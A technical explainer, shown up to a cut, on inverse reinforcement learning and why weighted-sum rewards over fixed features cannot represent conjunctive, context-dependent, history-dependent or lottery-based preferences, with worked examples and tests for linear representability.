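# Conjunctive, context-dependent and history-dependent preferences that linear rewards cannot express

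## What does it mean for a preference to be inexpressible in given features?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores situations by how good they are. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL is useful in practice because demonstrating a task can be easier or safer than writing down a reward for it (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

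An IRL method must assume a form for the reward. The oldest form, still common, is a weighted sum of a few measured facts, called features. Some ordinary preferences are inexpressible in the given features, meaning that no choice of weights reproduces them. For example, a person may want a robot at the desk with coffee, but place no value on coffee elsewhere or on the robot being at the desk without it. No weighting of "has coffee" and "at desk" can represent that preference.

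### Rewards as weighted sums

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s) for each state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)], the average total reward when the reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

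State features are numbers computed from the current state alone. For a household robot, let φ₁ be 1 when the robot has coffee and φ₂ be 1 when it is at the desk, and let each be 0 otherwise. The state also includes information that these features omit, such as the time of day, the battery level and who is at home. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with the same weights in every state. With weights of 2 and 1, the reward is 3 for having coffee at the desk, 2 for having coffee anywhere else and 1 for being at the desk without coffee.

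Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on a short consequence of this form. Write μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] for the feature expectations of a policy, meaning the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. Because the weights never change, they come out of the sum:

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

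A policy's return therefore depends only on its feature totals. Two robots that hold coffee for the same discounted time and stand at the desk for the same discounted time get the same return under every choice of weights, even if only one of them ever does both at once.

### How linear learners pick the weights

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated state and action sequences, given a decision process without its reward. The task has no unique answer, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal and so "explains" any demonstration. Assuming a linear reward narrows the search to a vector w but leaves much of this ambiguity, and the three usual linear learners differ mainly in how they resolve it.

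Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method averages over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, then repeats two steps. First, it finds the weight vector w, of length at most one, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Then it computes the best policy for that w and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls below a tolerance ε, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The mixture's return is therefore within ε of the expert's for any admissible weights, including the true ones, even if the last w is very different from them.

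Maximum margin methods place stricter requirements on the weights w. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for small weights under which the demonstrated behaviour outscores every alternative, by a margin that grows the further the alternative departs from the demonstration. The method allows violations of this margin but penalises them.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) treats the demonstrator as noisy. When transitions are deterministic, each path has a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the vector of reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. The method picks the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the model's expected totals, so fitting stops when the two match. Of all the distributions over paths that match those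 totals, the fitted one has the highest entropy. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the method to address two problems: many different policies match the same totals, and maximum margin methods do poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, as happens whenever a demonstrator makes mistakes.

Matching feature totals guarantees matching performance only if the true reward is linear in those features. The linear reward can be replaced while keeping the rest of the method. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) keeps the maximum entropy principle but replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sum with a kind of distance between features and reward parameters. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse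 reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses a linear reward model, and *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to the alignment of language models, states both the maximum margin and the maximum entropy methods in linear form.

### Four ways for a preference to fall outside

A preference is inexpressible in features φ when no weight vector w makes the linear reward rank the options as the person ranks them. The reward only has to match the ranking, not exact values, because, as Arora and Doshi note, an optimal policy stays optimal under affine changes to the reward (multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant). The household robot example shows four different ways a linear reward can fail to match a person's ranking.

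In the mildest case, the features determine the reward, but no weighted sum of them equals it. Suppose a person wants coffee at their desk, so the reward is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Weights that give no reward for coffee alone or for the desk alone also give none for the two together. This is a conjunctive preference, one kind of interaction, where the worth of one feature depends on the value of another. A preference about a single feature can also be inexpressible. If the person likes coffee at one temperature and dislikes it hotter or colder, the reward peaks in the middle of the scale, but a weighted temperature is always highest at one end. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives a bell curve around a preferred value, exp(−(φ − a)²), as an example of a reward that a linear model may approximate badly.

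Two artificial test worlds that Wulfmeier and colleagues used are further examples. In Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, a cell has positive reward if it lies within distance 3 of an object of one colour and within distance 2 of an object of another, and negative reward if only the distance-3 condition holds. In Binaryworld, each cell is red or blue, and the features are the colours of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

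Now suppose the person wants coffee at the desk in the morning but not in the evening, and the robot has no feature for the time of day. Two states with identical features then deserve different rewards, but even a neural network must give them the same reward if the features are its only input. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows how much missing features can matter, using a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner has a feature only for the middle cell. An expert who starts in a random cell heads right and then alternates between the two best cells. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between the two worst, passes through the middle cell exactly as often and at the same times. A learner that matches feature expectations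 therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, although by symmetry their true returns are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Haug and colleagues measure this with the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the true weight vector (scaled to length one) that lies in directions that do not affect the learner's features. If the learner exactly matches the expert on the learner's own features, their true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the five-cell row the risk is 1, the highest possible, because the one feature in use captures none of the reward.

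A preference can also depend on history. The person may want the robot to fetch the coffee before it visits the office. Once the robot is in the office with a cup, the present state may not record whether it came by earlier without one, and then even a complete list of present facts does not determine the reward. The line between this case and the missing time of day depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state includes a flag for "has already visited the office", the past visit becomes a present fact, and the remaining questions are whether the features include it and how they combine.

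Finally, a preference can be about the policy itself rather than its outcomes. Suppose two people share the house and there is one cup of coffee. The owner thinks it equally good for either to get it, but would rather the robot tossed a coin than always served the same person. Abbeel and Ng observe that a coin toss between two policies has the average of their feature expectations. Under a linear reward, its return is therefore the average of their returns, which cannot exceed both. A nonlinear score on what happens cannot express the preference either, because its expected value averages in the same way.

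### Why "in these features" matters

The preference for coffee at the desk becomes linear if we add a feature that equals 1 when the robot has coffee and is at the desk, then give it weight 1 and the others weight 0. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) calls the linear form "not restrictive" when the features are unconstrained, because one of them could be the reward itself. It also describes using one indicator feature for every possible transition, with each weight equal to that transition's reward. Any reward that depends only on the state is linear in one indicator per state, with each weight set to R(s). State indicators can also express the morning coffee preference, since morning and evening are different states, but they don't help with the owner's coin toss or with history that the state does not record.

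A preference is always inexpressible relative to a particular list of features, and one reason to keep that list short is limited data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a house make 1,048,576 states. If each state has its own indicator feature, a demonstration that passes through a few hundred states gives almost no information about the rest. Abbeel and Ng prove that (2k/(ε(1−γ))²)·log(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. This bound depends on the number of features, k, but not on the number of states. Their test grid had 16,384 cells and 64 features, one for each 16-by-16 block of cells. With δ at 0.05, using an indicator for each cell instead would raise the bound more than 400-fold. The data argument for a short list has less force in maximum entropy IRL, where Ziebart and colleagues give error bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the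 number of features.

Short feature lists are also readable. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 road segments and described any route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. From the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers, they learned weights that convert into seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every segment. On held-out trips, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, against 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. A taxi driver could look at the weight on left turns and say it was wrong, but nobody could check 300,000 separate weights this way.

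The same weights are also meaningful in another city, unlike an indicator for one Pittsburgh street. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that features are used because they transfer between environments in this way and generalise better.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still uses linear rewards. Its procedure chooses a set of outcome variables that take little effort to select and measure, then fits linear weights by asking a person to compare pairs of outcomes. Each answer rules out a half-space of possible weight vectors, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. This geometry requires a linear reward. Shi and Knox respond to the objection that preferences are not linear by repeating Ng and Russell's suggestion to put the nonlinearity into the features. This works when the designer already knows which combinations of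 variables matter, but it doesn't help when the purpose was to find that out. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) illustrates the trade-off. Its linear method needs fewer examples if suitable features are available, while its nonlinear method works with much less expressive features.

### From a wrong reward to a worse policy

Using a weighted sum may do little harm even when it cannot express a preference exactly. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum plus an error term, their method falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. In the coffee-at-the-desk example, the closest weighted sum gives each feature a weight of one third, and it is off by one third in three of the four combinations. Whether this error matters depends on what the robot then does.

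The standard measure is the expected value difference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) writes it as

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π\*] − E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π̂],

where r is the true reward, π\* the best policy for it, and π̂ the policy derived from the learned reward. Suppose the robot starts at the desk without coffee and needs four steps to come back with a cup: one into the hall, one to the kitchen where it picks the cup up, one back into the hall, one to the desk. Suppose too that a learner has settled on weights of one third each. With γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee and then staying put earns 5.2 under the learned reward, and never leaving the desk earns 3.3. The robot fetches the coffee, as the person wished, and the expected value difference is zero. With γ = 0.5 the figures are 0.54 and 0.67, so the robot stays where it is. It loses 0.125, which is all the true return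 there was to be had.

Arora and Doshi explain why a measure of this kind, which they call inverse learning error, is better than the more obvious ones. Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number is misleading, because different rewards can share an optimal policy and nearly identical rewards can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree can give too little weight to a single disagreement that ruins the task. Inverse learning error requires knowing the true reward, so it only works in tests where the experimenter wrote that reward. The owner who wants a coin toss has no true reward to write, so the expected value difference is undefined.

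## How can one tell whether a weighted sum can represent a preference?

A person's choices alone can show that no weighted sum represents them. Each choice puts one condition on the weights, and a short calculation shows whether any weights meet all the conditions. Unlike computing the expected value difference, this test doesn't require a true reward.

### Balanced comparisons

Suppose a person prefers option a to option b. An option may be a single state, with features φ(a), or a whole path or policy, in which case φ(a) stands for its feature totals. A linear reward agrees with the preference if w·φ(a) is greater than w·φ(b), that is, if

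w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

Each strict preference for a over b gives a difference vector d = φ(a) − φ(b), and the weights must have a positive dot product with every such vector.

Now suppose that some non-negative multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ, not all zero, make the difference vectors cancel:

λ₁d₁ + … + λₘdₘ = 0.

Then no weights can work. If w had a positive product with every dᵢ, taking the product of w with both sides would give a positive number on the left and zero on the right. The converse, that such multipliers exist whenever no weights work, follows from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. To see why, take all the weighted averages of the difference vectors. If zero is one of them, the weights in that average are the multipliers. If not, let w be the average closest to zero. Every difference vector then lies on or beyond the plane through w perpendicular to w, so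 w·dᵢ is at least |w|², which is positive, and w represents every preference.

When the features are whole numbers or fractions, the multipliers can be whole numbers. A multiplier of 3 means listing the same comparison three times. With these repeats included, the chosen options have the same feature totals as the rejected options, and we call the comparisons balanced. A linear reward gives equal total scores to two lists with equal feature totals, so it cannot score every chosen option above its rejected partner.

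Indifference between a and b requires w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) to be zero. The difference vector for an indifference can have a multiplier of either sign, because swapping a and b leaves the indifference unchanged. The preferences conflict if the difference vectors, each times its multiplier, sum to zero with no negative multipliers on strict preferences and a positive multiplier on at least one of them.

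For a long list of comparisons, a computer can do the search by solving a linear program. The program maximises a number t, subject to w·d ≥ t for every strict preference, w·d = 0 for every indifference, and every weight between −1 and 1. If the largest t is positive, the weights found represent all the comparisons. If it is zero, no weights do. The dual solution, which standard solvers also report, then contains the multipliers, and the comparisons with non-zero multipliers are the ones that conflict.

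If no weighted sum of k features fits a list of strict preferences, then some set of at most k + 1 of them already conflicts, however long the list. The conflict may come from an interaction between features, but the person may also have made a mistake or changed their mind. Asking those few questions again is a quick way to find out.

### Both, exactly one, and one before the other

Suppose a person wants either the radio or the television on, but not both and not silence. If 10 stands for the radio alone, 01 for the television alone, 11 for both and 00 for neither, the person prefers 10 to 11 and 01 to 00. The two chosen options add up to (1, 1), and so do the two rejected ones, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total score, although the preferences require the chosen pair to score higher. No weighted sum can represent both preferences, because the first requires a negative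 weight on the television and the second requires a positive one.

A driver who goes fast on a clear road and slowly near police has a preference of the same form. Let the features be "fast" and "police nearby". The driver prefers 10 (fast, clear) to 00 (slow, clear), and 01 (slow, police) to 11 (fast, police). The two preferred options again total (1, 1), as do the two rejected ones. This context reversal is the "exactly one" preference with different labels, since the driver wants to go fast exactly when there are no police.

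A weighted sum also cannot represent the preference for coffee at the desk, but here the conflict depends on an indifference. With "has coffee" and "at desk" as the features, the person prefers 11 to 10, which requires a positive weight on the desk. They are indifferent between 01 and 00, because the desk is worth nothing without coffee, and this requires a weight of zero. Without the indifferences, only the preferences for 11 over every other state would remain, and equal positive weights would satisfy them all.

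A single comparison can show that a weighted sum cannot represent a preference about the order of two subtasks. Suppose the person prefers fetching coffee and then visiting the office to the reverse order, and each feature counts 1 when its subtask is done. Without discounting, both orders total (1, 1). The difference vector is therefore zero, so no weights can give it the positive product that the preference requires.

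Discounting complicates this last case. With γ = 0.9 and one subtask per step, coffee first gives totals of (1, 0.9) and office first gives (0.9, 1), so a larger weight on coffee produces the right order. But that weight also ranks coffee alone above the office alone. If the person would choose the office when there is time for only one, the difference vectors are (0.1, −0.1) and (−1, 1). Ten copies of the first cancel one copy of the second, so again no weighted sum can represent both preferences.

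### Preferential independence

Decision theorists studied the same question well before IRL, usually for additive utilities, which are more flexible than linear rewards. An additive utility is a sum u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), where each attribute xᵢ has its own, possibly nonlinear, function uᵢ. For example, someone who likes coffee at a medium temperature can have an additive utility, but not one that is linear in temperature. An additive utility is a linear reward with one indicator feature for every value of every attribute, so the same test applies.

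An additive utility implies preferential independence, meaning that the preference between two options does not depend on the attributes where they agree. In the standard counterexample, a diner prefers red wine to white with meat, but white to red with fish. The main course is the same for both options in each comparison, yet the preferred wine depends on it. Red wine, white wine, meat and fish each appear once among the chosen meals and once among the rejected ones, so any additive utility gives the two pairs of meals the same total. The preferences require the chosen pair to have a higher total, so no choice of functions for wine and food can represent them.

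A weighted sum may be unable to represent a preference even when each attribute has a fixed better and worse direction. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, describe a school that judges students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages, where higher marks are always better. Among students with 40 in mathematics, the school prefers 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the reverse, because it wants some strength in science. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it prefers 60 in physics and 90 in languages. The two preferred students' marks add up to 120 in mathematics, 150 in physics and 150 in languages, and so do the two rejected students' marks. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same combined score, so it cannot score both preferred students above the students they were chosen over.

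Preferential independence does not guarantee an additive utility for yes-or-no features, even when it holds for every group of them. *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty* describes the condition, applied to every group of attributes, as ensuring an additive utility. But the classical theorem of this kind requires at least three attributes that matter, and they must vary finely enough that a change in one can offset a change in another, which price can do but yes-or-no features cannot.

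The proof comes from probability theory, where Bruno de Finetti asked when a ranking of events by likelihood can be represented by numerical probabilities. An event's probability is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities, so this is the same as asking when a ranking of bundles can be represented by a weighted sum of their items, with no negative weights. De Finetti's main condition, that adding the same outcomes to two events never changes which is likelier, is preferential independence for yes-or-no features. He conjectured that this and a few simpler conditions were sufficient. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with a five-outcome example.

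Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, describe a ranking of this kind that is easy to check. Give five items the weights 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22, and rank all the bundles by total weight. Items 1 and 2 together weigh 17, just below item 4 at 20, with no other bundle in between. Now swap those two in the ranking, and make the same swap wherever both sides gain the same extra items. The new ranking still satisfies de Finetti's condition, but four of its comparisons are balanced:

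- {1, 2} over {4}
- {2, 4} over {1, 5}
- {1, 4} over {2, 3}
- {3, 5} over {1, 2, 4}

Items 1, 2 and 4 appear twice on each side, and items 3 and 5 appear once. The last three comparisons hold under the original weights, each by a margin of 1, and adding them up implies that item 4 outweighs items 1 and 2 together. No weights would fit this ranking, even though a person who held it would pass every check for whether common items matter.

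Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing conditions, called cancellation conditions, which rule out balanced lists of every length that contain a strict preference. Edelman and colleagues state the theorem that a ranking satisfying de Finetti's conditions comes from a weighted sum exactly when it meets the cancellation condition for every length. Dana Scott restated the conditions in terms of linear algebra in 1964. His proof relies on a theorem about separating sets with a plane, as *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes, and is much like the argument for Farkas' lemma above.

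De Finetti's conditions already imply cancellation for lists of two and three comparisons, so the smallest counterexample needs four. There are no counterexamples with fewer than five items. For n ≥ 5 items, Conder and Slinko report in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture* that checking up to n + 1 comparisons is always enough and that the true requirement is never below n − 1. Peter Fishburn had conjectured that n − 1 always suffices, and the paper gives a counterexample. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) prove in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that no finite set of axioms can cover every n. The linear program is therefore more useful in practice than a checklist of axioms, since it replaces them all for any particular list of comparisons.

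### Preferences between lotteries

Most of the options so far have had certain outcomes. But a robot usually chooses between policies that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. Decision theorists call such a probability distribution a lottery. A weighted sum must meet much stricter conditions to represent preferences between lotteries than to represent preferences between certain outcomes.

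In the coffee-at-the-desk example, the reward is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. One routine leaves the robot at the desk with coffee half the time and away from the desk without coffee the other half. Another leaves it away from the desk with coffee half the time and at the desk without coffee the other half. Both routines have feature expectations of (1/2, 1/2), so every linear reward gives them the same value, (w₁ + w₂)/2, although their true values are 1/2 and 0.

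The general condition is additive independence, a standard idea in the literature around Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. A lottery's marginals are the probabilities it gives to the values of each attribute taken separately. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define attributes as additively independent when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals. The person must therefore not care whether the attributes tend to occur together. This condition holds exactly when the person's utility is additive.

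Bacchus and Grove illustrate the condition with someone who values being both healthy and wealthy at 5, being only healthy at 2, being only wealthy at 1 and being neither at 0. One lottery gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4 and is worth 2. Another gives "both" and "neither" a probability of 1/2 each and is worth 5/2. Both lotteries give a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, so any additive utility would give them the same value.

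This person's preferences between certain outcomes cause no trouble. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for wealth give scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the right order. The conflict only appears once there is risk. Its source is the interaction

u(11) − u(10) − u(01) + u(00),

which is zero for any additive utility and is 2 here. For coffee at the desk it is 1. A half-and-half mix of 11 and 00 is always worth half this amount more than a half-and-half mix of 10 and 01, which gives the difference of 1/2 between the robot's two routines. One can therefore look for an interaction by offering a person the two mixes and seeing whether they care which they get.

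Additive models remain popular even though they rule out interactions between attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, call them the most widely used in practice and also "quite restrictive". They are popular partly because the questions used to elicit preferences are easy to answer. People have difficulty weighing more than five or six attributes at a time, and an additive model allows most questions to concern one attribute, with the rest held fixed.

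### Sums over groups of attributes

Generalised additive independence is a compromise between treating every attribute separately and giving every possible outcome its own value. Fishburn proposed it in 1967, and Bacchus and Grove later gave it its current name. The designer chooses groups of attributes, which may overlap. The condition is that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations of attribute values within each group. Fishburn proved that this holds exactly when the utility is a sum with one term per group, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) explain in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*.

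The example in Gonzales and Perny (2005), *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, is a meal whose utility is

u₁(starter, main course) + u₂(main course, wine) + u₃(dessert).

The preference for wine can now depend on the main course, while the preference for dessert remains independent of the rest. If each course and the wine have five choices, there are 625 possible meals. The three terms need tables of 25, 25 and 5 entries, or 55 numbers in total, compared with 20 for a fully additive utility. The model is still linear if the features include indicators for pairs such as "fish with white wine", so the balanced-comparison test still works with the longer list of features.

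Multiplying the attributes' own scores together is simpler, but it fails for some ordinary preferences. Gonzales and Perny consider a diner who likes lamb with red wine best, is indifferent between lamb with white wine and a vegetable dish with either wine, and ranks beef below all of these, though better with red than with white. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum of a food score, a wine score and their product. We can set the scores for white wine and beef to 0. Since the diner is indifferent between lamb and vegetables with white wine, the two foods must then have equal scores. That would make them equally good with red wine too, but the diner prefers the lamb. Separate indicators for "lamb with red wine" and "beef with red wine" can represent this preference, because they let red wine improve the lamb and the beef without improving the vegetables.

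Overlapping groups make the numbers harder to interpret. Suppose the table for starters and main courses gives 10 to soup with lamb and 5 to soup with beef. If we subtract 5 from every lamb entry and add 5 to every beef entry, then make the opposite changes in the table for main courses and wine, the total for each meal is unchanged. But the first table now gives 5 to soup with lamb and 10 to soup with beef, so a person checking the model cannot tell from that table alone which main course the model favours. Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this by fixing a reference outcome and defining every term relative to it. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that the terms can all be made non-negative, with none falling when an attribute improves, if each group has at most two attributes and each attribute has a finite number of levels in a fixed order from worst to best.

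### Values, rankings and best choices

How much an interaction matters depends on what the designer needs the reward to do. If a robot must choose correctly between any two lotteries, its reward has to match the person's values up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. A weighted sum of health and wealth fails this requirement, even though weights of 2 and 1 correctly rank outcomes that are certain.

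Often a reward only needs to pick out the best available option. The test is then the same, except that it only includes comparisons between the intended winner and each alternative. A linear reward can make an option the sole winner exactly when its features are not a weighted average of the other options' features. For example, if temperature is the only feature, no linear reward can make coffee at 60 degrees the sole winner over coffee at 40 and 80 degrees, because 60 is the average of 40 and 80.

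When features are yes-or-no and every combination is available, a weighted sum can give any one combination the highest score by assigning 1 to each feature it has and −1 to each feature it lacks. For example, a weight of 1 for the radio and −1 for the television gives the highest score to turning on the radio alone, which satisfies the person who wants either the radio or the television. But if the radio breaks, silence scores higher than the television under the same weights.

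In the driving example, drivers choose their speed but not whether police are nearby, so they only ever compare fast with slow on a clear road, or fast with slow near police. Any weight on speed that ranks one of these pairs correctly ranks the other incorrectly. What a linear learner settles on in such cases is a separate question. So is whether any reward on states could make a given policy best, which David Abel and colleagues test with their own linear program.

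### How many preferences pass

The simplest preferences sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ options, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to sort them. A weighted sum reproduces a sorting if every acceptable option scores above some threshold and every unacceptable one scores below it. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) calls the sortings that a weighted sum can reproduce threshold functions. This standard is lenient, since options in the same class may have different scores. Even a preference that requires both coffee and being at the desk meets it, with a weight of 1 on each feature and a threshold of 1.5.

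With two features, 14 of the 16 sortings pass. The two that fail are "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither". The share that passes falls quickly as the number of features grows. The table also gives the figures for monotone sortings, in which adding a feature never makes an acceptable option unacceptable.

| Features | All sortings | Separable | Monotone sortings | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
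| 2 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 168 | 150 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 7,581 | 3,287 |

The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the number of separable sortings for each number of features under *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. For four features, *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) gives 1,880, or less than 3% of all sortings. The OEIS figure is 1,882 because it includes the two sortings that put every option in the same class.

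*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proves that as the number of features n grows, the number of separable sortings approaches twice the number of ways to choose n things from 2ⁿ − 1. Specifying a separable sorting takes roughly n² bits, while specifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. With ten features, a classical upper bound shows that fewer than 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sortings are separable.

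These figures make weighted sums look worse than they are, because people's preferences are not random sortings. Most of the 65,536 sortings of four features follow no rule that anyone would care about. Weighted sums separate 150 of the 168 monotone ones, or 89%, but only 43% with five features. Some of the failures with four features are realistic. A person might accept tea with lemon or coffee with milk, but not tea with milk or coffee with lemon. Each ingredient appears once in the accepted drinks and once in the rejected ones.

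On the other hand, a reward that must be exactly 1 for acceptable options and 0 for the rest is linear only if it is constant or depends on a single feature, even if we allow an added constant. With n features, that leaves 2n + 2 ways to sort the options, or 10 of the 65,536 with four features.

Separable sortings also take few examples to identify. Anthony shows that, with n features, an average of at most 2n well-chosen examples distinguish a separable sorting from every other separable sorting, and Xie proves that the average approaches 2n as n grows. With 20 features, that is an average of at most 40 of the 1,048,576 options. But this assumes that the sorting is separable, since many inseparable sortings agree with it on those examples and differ elsewhere.

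A perfect fit to comparisons also means little unless there are well over twice as many comparisons as features. If someone answers 2k comparisons by tossing a coin, and the difference vectors are in general position (any k of them are linearly independent), a counting formula of Thomas Cover's gives an even chance that some vector of k weights fits every answer. For a model with 22 features, like the one Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes, some set of weights would fit 44 random answers half the time. A balanced set of comparisons, however small, still rules out a linear reward.

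## What does a linear learner recover when features matter only in combination?

A linear learner returns weights even when no weights can represent the person's preference. Two small examples with exact solutions show which weights maximum entropy IRL returns. In both, each demonstration is one choice among four outcomes, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The demonstrator picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(reward). The learner uses the correct choice rule and has enough data to make sampling error negligible, so its only error is the assumption that the reward is linear in the features.

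### Coffee at the desk

Suppose a demonstrator chooses among four outcomes with probability proportional to exp(reward). Coffee at the desk has a reward of 2, and the other three outcomes (coffee elsewhere, the desk without coffee, and neither) each have a reward of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the demonstrator picks coffee at the desk with probability 7.39/10.39, or 71.1%, and each of the other outcomes with probability 1/10.39, or 9.6%. Coffee therefore appears in 80.7% of the choices, and so does the desk.

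Fitting stops when the model has each feature as often as the demonstrator does. Under a linear reward, the probability of an outcome is proportional to exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which is exp(w₁x₁) times exp(w₂x₂), so the model treats the two features as independent. It has coffee with probability exp(w₁)/(1 + exp(w₁)), and setting this to 0.807 gives

w₁ = log(0.807/0.193) = 1.43.

The weight on the desk is also 1.43. With these weights, the learner's behaviour looks close to the demonstrator's. It ends up with both features 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the demonstrator, and its average true reward is 1.30, compared with 1.42.

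Now suppose the office is locked, so the robot can fetch coffee but cannot take it to the desk. The robot knows that fetching it carries a penalty of 1. The true reward is −1 for fetching the coffee and 0 for staying put, but the learned reward for fetching it is 1.43 − 1 = 0.43, so a robot that maximises the learned reward fetches worthless coffee. The robot can also make the opposite mistake. If it is already at the desk and the penalty is 1.7, fetching coffee would gain 0.3, but the robot stays put because the learned weight of 1.43 is smaller than the penalty.

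More consistent demonstrations make the weights worse. If the reward for having both features is B, each weight is log((exp(B) + 1)/2), which is close to B − 0.69 when B is large. With B = 5, the demonstrator picks both features 98.0% of the time and the learner 97.4%, so their behaviour is hard to tell apart. But each weight is 4.31, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 4.31 to get coffee that it cannot take to the desk.

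### Exactly one of two appliances

Suppose the person who wants either the radio or the television on, but not both, gets a reward of 2 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator turns on the radio alone 44.0% of the time and the television alone 44.0% of the time, and picks "both" and "neither" 6.0% of the time each. Each appliance is on in half of the choices, so the linear learner gives each a weight of log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and picks all four outcomes equally often. Its average true reward is 1.00, against 1.76 for the demonstrator. More data would not change what the learner recovers, because its choices already match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly.

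| Outcome | Both wanted: demonstrator | Both wanted: learner | Exactly one wanted: demonstrator | Exactly one wanted: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 71.1% | 65.2% | 6.0% | 25% |
| First only | 9.6% | 15.5% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Second only | 9.6% | 15.5% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Neither | 9.6% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 25% |

Other linear learners can do worse. Abbeel and Ng's method accepts any mixture of policies that matches the demonstrator's feature totals, including one that turns on both appliances half the time and neither the other half, for a true reward of 0. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this only because it spreads its choices as evenly as the totals allow.

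The demonstrator's choices do contain the missing information. Under the exponential rule, the difference in reward between two outcomes equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The demonstrator picks the radio alone 7.39 times as often as both appliances, so its reward is higher by log(7.39) = 2. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to tasks with many steps. Its method relates the values of the actions in each state through their log probabilities, then solves a set of linear equations for the immediate rewards. In its basic form, the method needs no features and doesn't restrict the shape of the reward. Another version in the paper uses neural networks to handle continuous states.

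### Main effects and interactions

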